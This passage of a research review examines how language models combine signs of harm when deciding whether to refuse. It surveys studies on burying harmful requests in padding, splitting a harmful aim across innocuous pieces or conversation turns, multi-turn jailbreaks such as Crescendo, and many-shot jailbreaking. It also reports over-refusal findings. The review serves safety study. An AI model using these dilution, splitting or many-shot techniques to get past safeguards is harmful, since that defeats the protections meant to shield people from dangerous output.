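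Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model handles harmful and harmless sentences, peaked when a quarter of the prompt was harmful. The abstract describes this as a peak in performance, but recall and precision for the harmful sentences kept rising until half the prompt was harmful, the highest share tested. Macro-F1 levelled off or fell because the models mistakenly flagged more harmless sentences. Qwen and Mistral showed the same pattern in lists of up to 30,000 tokens.

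Some of the rise in recall would occur even if the models flagged sentences at random. In long lists, the models flagged a share of sentences that stayed close to the true share of harmful ones. Random flagging at that rate would give a recall of 5% when 5% of the list is harmful and 50% when half of it is. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that harmful sentences are easier to recognise when they make up more of the list.

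The models were better at estimating how much of a list was harmful than at finding the harmful sentences. Suppose that 10 of 200 sentences are harmful and a model flags 10, 6 of them correctly. Its estimate of the share is perfect, but it has missed 4 harmful sentences and flagged 4 harmless ones. These errors cancel out if the decision depends on the average score of the sentences, but if it depends on the highest score, one harmless sentence with a high score is enough for a refusal.

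A model that follows the maximum rule can miss many harmful sentences and still refuse. If it has a 40% chance of recognising each one, it has a 99.4% chance of recognising at least one of ten. Low recall matters most when a document contains only one or two harmful sentences.

Explicit harm was also easier to detect than implied harm, both in single sentences and in long lists. When shown single sentences from a version of the offensive-language data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Qwen flagged 86.6% of the explicitly offensive ones but only 59.1% of the implicitly offensive ones. A harmful passage can therefore have a low score before anyone adds harmless text around it.

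### A harmful request inside padding

Newer models are much better at rejecting a single harmful request in a very long text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* as a control for another experiment. They inserted one openly harmful request, word for word, into a long context and ended the prompt with a neutral instruction to synthesise the information. They used 100 requests and 15 models, and counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the answer the highest score for fulfilling the request.

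Without filler text, all 15 models were safe every time. On average, they were safe 96% of the time with 16,000 tokens of context and 95% with 64,000. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at 100% with 64,000 tokens, as the maximum rule predicts. A plain average of token scores would have fallen to almost nothing, because a 20-token request makes up only 0.03% of a prompt that long.

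Gemini 3 Flash's safety rate fell from 100% to 72% and then to 55% as the amount of harmless text grew. The model had to find the buried request to fulfil it, so the filler text must have weakened its tendency to refuse rather than hidden the passage. The neutral instruction also prompts a model to look for something to act on, and noticing a harmful paragraph while doing something else may be harder.

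In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used much more padding and got less orderly results. They tested *agents*, models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a web search. They took the harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, using the version that spells out every step. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages related to the type of harm, or other tasks with an instruction to ignore them.

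With random tokens after the task, refusal rates moved in different directions:

- **GPT-4.1-nano** refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. At 800,000 tokens it refused less than at 200,000.
- **Grok 4 Fast** refused about 80% without padding. For 200,000 tokens the paper gives two figures, about 10% in the abstract and half the original rate in the results.
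- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then abruptly more as the prompt approached its limit of 128,000.
- **GPT-5** had a very high refusal rate at every length.

GPT-5's steady refusal rate fits the maximum rule, and Grok's falling rate fits the average rule. But Grok's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero by 200,000 tokens, so it had largely stopped working. GPT-4.1-nano's rising rate fits neither rule if random tokens score zero for harm. Its score on harmless tasks also halved, from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some refusals in long prompts. A model may decline a task because it can no longer understand the prompt.

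GPT-4.1-nano completed the most of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens, and other tasks. Some of those other tasks were themselves harmful, so the results don't cleanly compare harmless texts. Completion can also fall either because a model refuses or because it loses track of what it is doing.

Hadeliya and colleagues also distinguished refusing at once from refusing midway. For example, an agent might search for information for a disinformation campaign and then decline to post the result. Only a small percentage of refusals came midway, but that share grew with longer padding, especially in Grok. An agent that refuses midway may already have done some of the harm.

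Refusals partway through a task also make it harder to infer how a model pools signs of harm. An agent rereads the prompt before each step, along with whatever its tools have returned, so it has several chances to refuse. If it had a 10% chance of refusing at each of five steps, it would refuse 41% of tasks. If padding makes an agent stop earlier or take more steps, its refusal rate can change even if its response to the harm cue stays the same.

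### Tool use in newer models

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested more recent models on harmful requests that combine text with an image. One example is the question "How can I do this?" with a picture of a pickpocket at work. In one condition the model answered directly, and in the other it could first use tools, for example to zoom in or read text in the image. Tool use raised the percentage of requests that the models failed to refuse:

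| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 |

The average increase over 11 models was 5.7 points. Takehi and colleagues attribute part of it to "context dilution", in which tool outputs pile up and bury the harmful request. They found that, among requests a model had refused without tools, it failed to refuse more often in runs with more tool calls. But a model that has decided to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools, so this pattern could arise without dilution.

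Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer is a better test because the researchers controlled the repetition. It lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average. If the model combined fixed scores, a repeated cue would raise their average or sum but not their maximum. However, the repetition put the cue next to the answer, so position could also explain the improvement.

Another of their experiments makes it less likely that harmless material was diluting the harm. They gave the models a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. If it were dilution, returning the whole harmful image again should have caused fewer failures than returning a cropped part of it. The failure rates were almost identical, at 34.0% and 34.2%. Calling a tool may therefore matter more than what the tool adds to the prompt.

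### When the surrounding text is about the same subject

Text on the same subject as a harmful request can increase unsafe answers by more than dilution alone would. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired 400 risky instructions with random words, text about a different safety issue, or the text each instruction was written for, all of the same length. The four models they tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, gave the most unsafe answers with the matching text. Random words and text about a different issue had similar effects.

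They also varied the length of the text, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew, as expected if they average harm across the text. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, although an average would have kept falling. Those first 500 words were the most relevant, so they may have given the models material for an answer or made the request seem more legitimate. If so, their harm score would be negative rather than zero.

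In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that models gave the fewest unsafe answers when the added documents were safe and irrelevant, and the most when one of them contained the harmful answer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), by contrast, Llama 3 8B gave 81.8% of its unsafe answers when the added documents were safe, and it sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes.

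Neither result fits a rule that harmless text always dilutes harm by the same amount. A model may also give a safer answer for reasons unrelated to refusal. For example, if it tries to answer from documents that don't cover the question, it may have nothing harmful to report.

### Harmless tasks on harmful material

A harmless request, such as to translate or summarise a text, may come with a harmful text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine such tasks. On average, the nine models tested produced harmful output for 51.2% of requests to translate the text, 40.0% of requests to summarise it and 31.9% of requests to polish it.

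Newer models were not consistently safer. Across all tasks, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output 35.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 38.9%, compared with 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3% for Llama 3 8B. Refusing and writing a harmless summary of a harmful text both count as safe, so a low rate of harmful output doesn't necessarily mean a high refusal rate.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should refuse such tasks. Chu and colleagues argue that it should, as one association's code of ethics requires of professional translators. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) treats a refusal to translate a question about making chlorine gas as an error, because translation is a legitimate task. A journalist or content moderator may need such a translation.

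Maskey and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's response to sensitive text depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Translate the text | 36.7 |
| Classify its sentiment | 27.7 |
| Pick out keywords | 24.0 |
| Label each word's part of speech | 1.6 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.5 |

The number of prompts ranged from 47 for sentiment to 645 for keywords, so small differences between tasks mean little. But the gap between translating and labelling is too large to ignore. Repetition of the sensitive text in the output doesn't fully explain the gap, because a list of labelled words repeats it too. If the model compared the strongest cue in the text, or the average or sum of the cues, with a fixed threshold, the task would make no difference. The task must therefore change either the scores of the cues or the threshold.

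*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) measured how often Llama 3 8B refused harmless questions when they were accompanied by mixtures of harmless and harmful documents. Sets of three harmless documents had little effect on the refusal rate. Replacing one of the three with a harmful document doubled the rate, and it rose further as the number of harmful documents increased.

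The study also increased the number of documents from three to seven while keeping the pattern of harmful and harmless ones fixed, and refusals rose by about 20 to 25%. This increase fits a sum better than an average, but it also fits the maximum rule, since a larger set is more likely to contain a document that triggers a refusal on its own.

### Copies, shares and variety

Chu and colleagues came closer to separating the three rules. They shortened 94 hateful passages to about 100 tokens each, combined them in different ways, and asked six older models to translate them. Human annotators judged whether the output was harmful. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom refused anything, so the useful results come from Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

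The table compares the results with what each rule predicts if all harmful passages have the same score and harmless ones score zero:

| Change to the text | Maximum | Average | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of one harmful passage, with no harmless text | Same | Same | More refusal | Little change in Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo; more harmful output from Llama 2 and 3 near their length limits |
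| Harmless passages in place of some copies | Same | Less refusal | Less refusal | More harmful output |
| Different harmful passages instead of copies | Same | Same | Same | Less harmful output |

Replacing nine of ten copies of a harmful passage with harmless text raised the rate of harmful translations by 28.9 percentage points in Llama 3, 32.2 in GPT-4 Turbo, 34.4 in Llama 2 and 48.9 in Gemma. The same harmful passage came first each time, so a rule that gives each passage a fixed score and uses only the highest cannot explain the change.

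Averaging the signs of harm explains this result and the small effect of extra copies, but not the effect of variety. When five different harmful passages replaced five copies of one passage, GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell by 30 points. Adding the signs on the log-odds scale could explain all of these results except the Llama models' behaviour near their length limits, provided that copies add nothing and harmless text can count slightly against harm.

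However, the result on variety has a weakness, because Chu and colleagues used the same four harmful passages as the additional ones in every varied prompt. If one of the four was especially alarming, it could have triggered most of the refusals alone, as the maximum rule predicts. Testing the models on each of the four separately would show whether this happened.

The maximum rule could also be consistent with the effect of harmless text if context changes the scores, as it seems to for single words. For instance, a hateful paragraph among news stories may look like a quotation in a report. An experimenter could test this by comparing news stories with equally long harmless text that wouldn't make the paragraph look like a quotation, such as recipes.

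### Where the harmful passage stands

Ghorbanpour and Fraser put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token list. Llama and Qwen found them most reliably at the beginning and least reliably at the end. Mistral was similar, but on two datasets it did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning. The models had to give the sentence numbers in ascending order, so a model that ended its answer too soon would mostly miss late sentences. The effect may therefore come partly from how the models write their answers rather than how they read the list.

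Chu and colleagues had models translate text in which one harmful passage sat among four harmless ones. Harmful translations seemed least likely when the harmful passage came last. Llama 3's rate of harmful translations was highest, at 80.0%, when the passage came third, and Llama 2's was highest, at 51.1%, when it came fourth. Gemma's and GPT-4 Turbo's rates were lowest when it came last. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that a harm word in the middle of a prompt raises refusal less than one at either end.

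Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a different pattern, producing fewer harmful translations when the harmful passage was in the middle of the text than when it was at the beginning. The annotators found that these models had skipped the middle of the text rather than refused. The position of a harmful passage can therefore make it less likely to trigger a refusal and also less likely to appear in the output, and a count of harmful outputs doesn't separate these two effects.

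Hadeliya and colleagues compared padding before and after the harmful task. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok's ability to carry out the task declined faster when the padding came after it, which put the instructions far from the point where the model begins to act. The comparison measured how much of the task the models completed, so it doesn't show which placement makes a model most likely to refuse a harmful request.

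### Recognising harm without acting on it

The models could recognise the harm in many of the passages they translated. Chu and colleagues repeated the translation task on the original hateful passages, but told the models to check the text for safety first. The rate of harmful output was then below 5% in five of the six older models, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it fell from 100% to 27.7%. The models' actions matched their own judgments of the text in more than 93.5% of cases.

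So these models could recognise the harm and would refuse once they had stated it, but a plain translation request often didn't lead them to do either. This makes Ghorbanpour and Fraser's recall figures weaker evidence about refusal, since their instructions explicitly asked for the harmful sentences. A model that finds most of them when asked may still translate the whole list without objection. The safety check used passages without harmless text around them, so it doesn't show how well the instruction would work on a long document.

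A separate classifier can check every text whether or not the model does, but dilution affects classifiers too. Chu and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to screen prompts before they reached GPT-5.2. The classifier blocked enough of the hateful passages sent alone that no harmful translations got through. When they placed each passage second among four texts, with ordinary news stories as the other three, the rate of harmful translations was 95.7%.

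When the classifier instead examined the text in chunks of at most 300 words, the rate fell to 17.0%. With the newer Llama Guard 3, chunking reduced it from 75.5% to 3.2%. Blocking a prompt whenever any chunk looks harmful applies the maximum rule outside the classifier. OpenAI's Moderation API, another classifier, let through only 5.3% even without chunks, so dilution is not inevitable when a classifier reads a whole text of this length.

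Because this check uses only the highest score among the chunks, it misses harm that is split into mild pieces. Each extra chunk also adds a chance of a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per chunk, a harmless document of 100 chunks would have a 63% chance of being blocked.

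## A harmful aim that no single passage or turn states

Some harmful aims become clear only when several passages are read together. Suppose one page of a long file mentions that an office is empty after eight, and another that the code to its safe is under the keyboard. Neither sentence is alarming, but together they would help a burglar. All three formulas would score the pair at zero, so to refuse, a model has to combine the pieces and judge the result. If the pieces are mildly suspicious, adding up their scores could also lead to a refusal, so an experiment on inferred aims has to establish how alarming each piece is on its own.

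### The same aim, stated and inferred

Fu and colleagues also tested requests whose harmful aim a model has to infer. They used the same 15 models and 100 requests as in their test of openly harmful requests inside padding, which served as the control. In the new versions, the aim follows from several incomplete pieces of information scattered through text from books. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction.

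The *safety ratio* is the percentage of answers that did not get the judge's highest score for fulfilling the request. The table shows its average over the 15 models:

| How the aim appears | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two complementary pieces | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Three pieces in a chain | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Four pieces with an unstated link | 52 | 40 | 40 |

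The gap between stated and inferred aims was already 44 percentage points without any filler, so dilution cannot be its main cause. The gap grew to 53 points at both longer lengths. The small differences between the three inferred versions don't show that longer chains of inference weaken refusal, because the versions differ in the number of pieces as well as in the reasoning they require.

The safety ratio differs from a refusal rate because an incomplete harmful answer, or an answer from a model that misunderstood the prompt, can also count as safe. *MSTS* (2025), a test of prompts whose unsafe meaning is clear only when the text and image are combined, found that some models were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the prompts.

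In the stated version, the user asks for harmful information, while in the inferred version, the user supplies pieces of information and asks the model to combine them. Models often rework harmful material that a user supplies, as Chu and colleagues found with translation, so part of the gap may come from the kind of task rather than from the need to infer the aim.

A separate model checked the 300 inferred versions and found that no piece stated the whole request, but 54% of the versions contained at least one piece with a harm cue. In those cases, a model could refuse because of a cue alone, without working out the aim.

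GPT-5.2 answered safely in 92 of the 100 four-piece cases without filler, but the check found a cue, meaning something suspicious in a single piece, in only 54 of the 100. At least 38 of the safe answers therefore came in cases where the check found no cue. Unless the check missed many weak cues or these answers were just incomplete, GPT-5.2 was judging the assembled request, which no maximum, average or sum of fixed passage scores can do.

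### Differences between models

The averages conceal a wide spread. This table gives the safety ratio for nine of the models, with the three inferred versions averaged:

| Model | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
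| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |

You can't tell much about how a model handles inferred aims from how it handles stated ones. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-oss-120b had nearly the same ratio for stated aims at 64,000 tokens, but without filler GPT-oss-120b was safe on 91% of the inferred aims and Gemini 3 Pro on 35%. The newest models tested date from around the end of 2025, so current ones may do better.

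Averaged over all models, the ratio for inferred aims fell from 55% to 43% over the first 16,000 tokens, then hardly changed as the text quadrupled. A plain average of harm scores would have kept falling, as GPT-oss-120b's ratio did. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next became safer with filler, perhaps because they more often failed to find or connect the pieces.

GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio depended on the distance between the pieces, while their position in the text made little difference. In prompts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, the ratio averaged 86% with the pieces side by side and 68% with them spread over the whole text. Spreading them over only a quarter of the text gave a ratio no higher than spreading them over all of it. Distance had almost no effect on the smaller GPT-oss-20b, which averaged 74% with the pieces side by side and 72% with them spread over the whole text.

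None of the three formulas depends on how far apart the cues are, so the result for GPT-oss-120b suggests that the model combines nearby cues more easily than distant ones.

### Whether the models had recognised the aim

Fu and colleagues tested whether the models could connect the pieces by replacing each harmful aim with a harmless one from the same field and splitting it in the same way. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the harmless aim in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. But at 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to only 2% of the harmful aims split into two or three pieces. Difficulty in finding and connecting the pieces therefore doesn't explain its failures.

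Connecting the pieces is not the same as recognising that the result is harmful. The researchers examined this in 900 written chains of reasoning by GPT-oss-20b, at three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Safe (%) | Unsafe, harm not recognised (%) | Unsafe, with a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 72.7 | 20.3 |
| Medium | 60 | 21.7 | 17.7 |
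| High | 76 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

At low effort, the model failed to identify the harm in 78% of its unsafe answers. At high effort, it failed to do so in 57%, and in the other 43% it detected a problem but still complied. These figures are based on the text the model generated, which may omit information present in its activations.

More reasoning also helped GPT-oss-120b, especially in long prompts. At 64,000 tokens, its safety ratio rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without filler, the corresponding ratios were 72%, 91% and 92%.

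A system prompt that told the models to consider the potential harm of the combined information had a similarly large effect. It raised the average safety ratio from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2.

Such a reminder might work simply by lowering the threshold for refusal. That could partly explain the results for GPT-5.2, whose refusal rate on sensitive but harmless queries rose from 2.3% to 13.3%, and for GPT-oss-20b, whose rate rose from 4.7% to 11.7%. It doesn't explain the result for GPT-4.1, whose refusal rate on these queries fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. GPT-4.1 could evidently judge many of the assembled requests but didn't do so by default.

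Safety training for reasoning models had a less favourable trade-off. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both were safe on every stated aim, and their ratios for inferred aims were 82% and 55%, up from 34% in the original. But over-refusal on a test of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%, respectively. A lower threshold for refusal would produce both the higher ratios and the extra refusals.

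### Images and text that are harmful only together

The problem is simpler when there are only two pieces, an image and a caption. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,187 image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe, judging the image alone, the text alone and the combination. The researchers then asked models to classify the pairs, which measures whether models recognise harm rather than whether they refuse.

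The models classified about 90% of the pairs correctly when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% when a safe image and safe text were unsafe together. They also tended to overrate the harm of a safe or borderline pair if one of its parts was unsafe, which is consistent with the maximum rule.

In 34% of the wrong answers that Palaskar and colleagues analysed, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly when it saw them separately, so misreading the parts does not explain all of these errors. Telling the models to assess the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51% to 57% but did not help the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models therefore seem unable to judge an image and text together even when told to. The reminder in Fu and colleagues' test worked well, but the tasks differ too much to show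 whether images are the reason for the difference.

### Harm that emerges over a conversation

A user can also pursue a harmful aim over several turns without ever stating it. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared how three assistants responded to a harmful aim presented in one message and to the same aim pursued by a simulated user over a conversation. All three gave much more harmful answers in the conversations. Because the simulated user adapted each message to the assistant's last reply, the difference reflects persuasion as well as the spreading of cues across turns.

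*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) measured what happens inside models during such conversations. The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the published attack methods Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. In each method, another model plays the user for up to ten turns.

The researchers computed harmfulness directions from activations at the last token of the user's message, subtracting the average for harmless goals from the average for harmful ones. They tested each direction on conversations about 50 new harmful and 50 new harmless goals. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The paper reports the results mainly in charts.

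Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as the turns went on, especially with Crescendo and ActorAttack. This alone doesn't show that the models were adding up cues. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may express the harmful intent more explicitly, in which case the strongest single cue would also get stronger.

Varying how much of the conversation the models saw gives better evidence that they combine turns. Separation was best with the full history and generally worse with only the latest message. It was also worse when the researchers merged the conversation into one message without changing the words. A score that depends only on the text, whether a maximum, an average or a sum, would not change if the turn boundaries were removed.

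The direction may partly track an attacker's style as well as harm. The harmful goals led to attacks and the harmless ones to ordinary dialogue, so a longer history also gives more evidence of that style. The transfer results support this possibility. A direction usually worked best on the attack method that produced it and less well on the others, with X-Teaming the weakest. Directions from different methods also had low to moderate *cosine similarity*, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

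Husieva and Alvarez looked for a refusal-related signal by comparing successful and failed attacks at the token that ends the user's turn. The resulting direction separated these two groups less well and less consistently than the harmfulness directions separated theirs, and it aligned only weakly with those directions. They conclude that the attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. This agrees with studies of single requests that find separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

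However, their method would produce a weak alignment even if the two signals were closely related. Successful and failed attacks all pursue harmful goals, so subtracting one average from the other removes much of the harmfulness they share. The two kinds of direction also come from different tokens. And an attack can fail because the model answered poorly, so failure is only a rough stand-in for refusal. The researchers did not steer the models along any of these directions, so the study is correlational.

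In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened against attacks. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless answers to single requests, then applied it to the model's final harmful answer. As they included more preceding turns, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, with the sharpest drop usually after the first added turn. When they replaced the conversation with a plain statement of the aim, the classifier labelled many more of the same tokens as harmful.

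The two studies are compatible. Husieva and Alvarez read the user's message and got the best separation with directions built from conversations, while Bullwinkel and colleagues read the model's answer with a classifier trained only on single requests. A model could represent the harm in a conversation in a way that this classifier misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may respond to some difference other than harmfulness.

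Even so, their result is hard to explain if the model takes the maximum or the sum of positive cues, because adding earlier turns should never lower either. The result would make sense if the model averaged the cues, or if the earlier turns made the answer look harmless. Unlike Husieva and Alvarez, they found almost no change when they merged the conversation into one message.

### Never combined, or combined without effect

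When a model fulfils an aim that it would have refused if the user had stated it, the model may never have combined the cues, or it may have combined them without the result affecting its decision.

The near-perfect recovery of harmless aims seems to rule out the first explanation, at least for the three models that Fu and colleagues tested. But they measured recovery from finished answers, and a model could write the pieces one by one and reach the complete procedure only at the end of its reply. The important question for a model that doesn't reason before answering is whether it can assemble the aim before its first token.

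Tests with harmless facts suggest that some models are better than others at combining separate facts without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions that require chaining facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and GPT-4 about 10%. When the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors on two- or three-step questions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) likewise found that models can combine new facts without written reasoning if the facts appear in the same prompt.

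Small models are much worse at chaining facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models trained, with 8 billion parameters, began to chain two facts, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of that ability. A failure to combine the cues is therefore a plausible explanation for models of that size, and would be more likely with longer prompts. It is less plausible for the strongest models. Still, Greenblatt told the models what to work out, whereas Fu and colleagues gave a neutral instruction and did not ask whether the combined information was dangerous.

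Models often recognise that a request is harmful but don't refuse it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images and sound, using separate questions to check whether they understood the harm in each request. The assistants refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they understood and 24.4% of the rest. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports cases in which harmful intent was readable midway through a network, but whether the model refused depended on whether one later layer was run or skipped. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), models with access to tools retain much of the information about harmfulness but apply a different threshold to it.

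GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning suggests that many failures fall between the two explanations. At low effort, the model usually combined the pieces well enough to answer but didn't recognise the result as harmful. It then has no harm score for the combined aim to compare with a threshold, however sensitive it is to a stated request. The benefit of reminders and longer reasoning fits this account, since both make the model more likely to judge the combined aim before it replies.

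A direct test would measure the signal along the harmfulness direction at the end of Fu and colleagues' prompts, before the model responds. If the signal were as strong when the model fulfils an inferred harmful aim as when it refuses a stated one, the model would be detecting the harm but failing to refuse. A weak signal would mean that the model had either not combined the pieces or had combined them without detecting the harm.

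## Many example exchanges before a harmful request

A user can fill a prompt with examples of an assistant answering questions that a safety-trained model would refuse, and then make the real request. In experiments, many models become more likely to answer it as the number of examples increases. Adding examples therefore increases the encouragement to comply rather than the evidence of danger.

### The power law

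In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested prompts with up to several hundred made-up exchanges. Claude 2.0, a leading model of the time, gave no harmful answers after 5 examples and gave them consistently after 256. The researchers also measured how unlikely each model found a particular harmful reply, using the negative logarithm of its probability. This number, often called the *surprise*, is zero for a reply that is certain to come and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Its average over many requests followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

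$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ how fast it falls, and $K$ the level it can't fall below. If $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the surprise, from 4 at 4 examples to 2 at 16 and 1 at 64. The corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 13.5% and 37%. On logarithmic axes, this curve is a straight line. Its intercept depends on $C$ and its slope on $\alpha$.

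The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the attack relies on *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger Claude 2.0 models tended to need fewer examples than smaller ones.

The topics of the examples mattered as well as their number. When the real request was about deception, examples only about discrimination failed to elicit harmful answers, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. The number of examples alone can't explain this difference. It would make sense if the model infers what kind of assistant the conversation shows, because answers on one topic are weak evidence of how that assistant would handle others.

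### What training does to the curve

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not change the slope. Training on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful examples had the same effect. In the invented case above, doubling $C$ to 16 would raise the number of examples needed to reach a surprise of 2 from 16 to 64. An attacker with enough room in the prompt could still reach that level.

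Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got a different result from training. They used three collections of harmful requests and one in which the examples show an assistant insulting the user. This table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate:

| Collection | No examples | 4 examples | Most examples tested | Most examples, after extra training |
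|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 95 | 96 | 56 | 98 |
| Harmful requests 2 | 99 | 94 | 71 | 99 |
| Harmful requests 3 | 99 | 97 | 79 | 96 |
| Insults | 98 | 58 | 4 | 100 |

The number of examples went up to 28 for the third collection and 48 for the others. Four examples were enough to make the model insult people fairly often, but they hardly affected its answers to harmful requests.

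The extra training used about 4,000 conversations, including prompts full of bad examples followed by a good reply. It both raised and flattened the curve. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. For the second and third collections of harmful requests, the slope became slightly positive, so additional examples made the harmful reply a little less likely. For the first collection, the slope stayed negative, at −0.011, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that the model would begin to give harmful answers at about 256 examples.

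Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because half of the bad conversations used made-up labels for the user and the assistant instead of the model's own. They also tested the model without this training, assuming that the chat software strips the real labels from a user's text and an attacker has to invent others. Even then, the model gave appropriate replies to 99% or 100% of the harmful requests. Anil and colleagues, however, had found that unusual labels made the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective, if anything. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small Llama model couldn't parse the invented labels.

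### A Bayesian account

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how the examples combine. It treats the model as weighing two hypotheses. In their main experiments, hypothesis $c$ is that the assistant has a certain personality, or *persona*, and $c'$ is that it doesn't. If $x$ stands for the examples in the prompt, Bayes' theorem on the log-odds scale gives

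$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}.$$

The left side is the *posterior* log-odds, after the model has processed the examples. The first term on the right is the *prior* log-odds, before it has processed them. Safety training should make this term strongly negative for an unwanted persona. The last term is the evidence from the examples.

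If every example were independent and equally informative, $N$ examples would supply $N$ times the evidence of one. Models learn more slowly than that, as the power law showed. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the total by a discount of $N^{-\alpha}$, which makes the evidence proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. When $\alpha = 0$, this is a plain sum, and the closer $\alpha$ gets to 1, the less each further example adds. Bayes' theorem doesn't require this discount. An ideal reasoner would discount examples that partly repeat each other, but Bigelow and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ by fitting the model's behaviour.

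The third step uses a *sigmoid*, the S-shaped logistic curve, to turn belief into behaviour. The researchers assume that the model gives an answer that fits the persona with a probability equal to its belief in the persona.

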